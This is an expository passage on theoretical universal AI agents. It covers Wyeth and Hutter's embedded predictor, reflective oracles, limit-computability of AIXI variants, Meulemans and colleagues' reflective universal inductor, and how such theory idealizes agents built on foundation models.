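Computability becomes a problem when the agent must consider every computable universe. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* discusses an agent by Wyeth and Hutter that predicts its actions and percepts jointly, but without an oracle. This agent's behaviour lies outside its own class of hypotheses, so it has no grain of truth. Wyeth and Hutter show that it fails to learn from some sequences of actions and percepts.

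With a reflective oracle, embedded agents can consider all computable universes as well as universes that contain agents like themselves. They can have different priors and plan infinitely far ahead. No computer can run these agents exactly, although the oracle can be limit computable. Ordinary AIXI is harder to approximate in one respect, because its exact choices are not limit computable. The choices are limit computable for a version of AIXI that accepts any action within a fixed margin of the best.

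Meulemans and colleagues also construct an alternative called a reflective universal inductor. Its oracle answers queries about the agent's own predictions, such as whether the next bit will be 1 with probability greater than p. The agent makes these predictions by averaging over programs that can query the same oracle. Unlike a reflective oracle, the inductor gives no weight to computations that never finish. The drawbacks are that agents must all share one prior and can plan only finitely many steps ahead, because each program can make only a limited number of queries before it outputs its next bit. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an inductor exists, but do not know whether it is unique. It cannot be computable, because a program could again defeat its predictions by always outputting the bit predicted to be less likely.

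An agent that plans only a few steps ahead can use predictions of its own behaviour to estimate what happens after those steps. As it learns that planning always improves on those predictions, it predicts better behaviour from itself, which extends its effective horizon. A proof that this leads to optimal planning needs another assumption, about actions the agent does not take. Roughly, the gap between the agent's predicted behaviour and the best possible behaviour must not be much larger after an unusual action than after the actions it normally takes. This assumption fails for a universal prior that favours simple universes, but agents that gradually lengthen their planning horizon do not need it.

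Meulemans and colleagues see their theory as an idealized account of AI agents built on foundation models, which are large networks trained to predict broad collections of data. When such a network predicts a record of alternating actions and observations, it estimates conditional probabilities. It does not easily allow causal interventions, which is one reason they chose the evidential formula. They add that developers usually treat the trained network only as a starting point for a policy and then improve that policy using past rewards, whereas an embedded Bayesian agent keeps using its predictions to plan.
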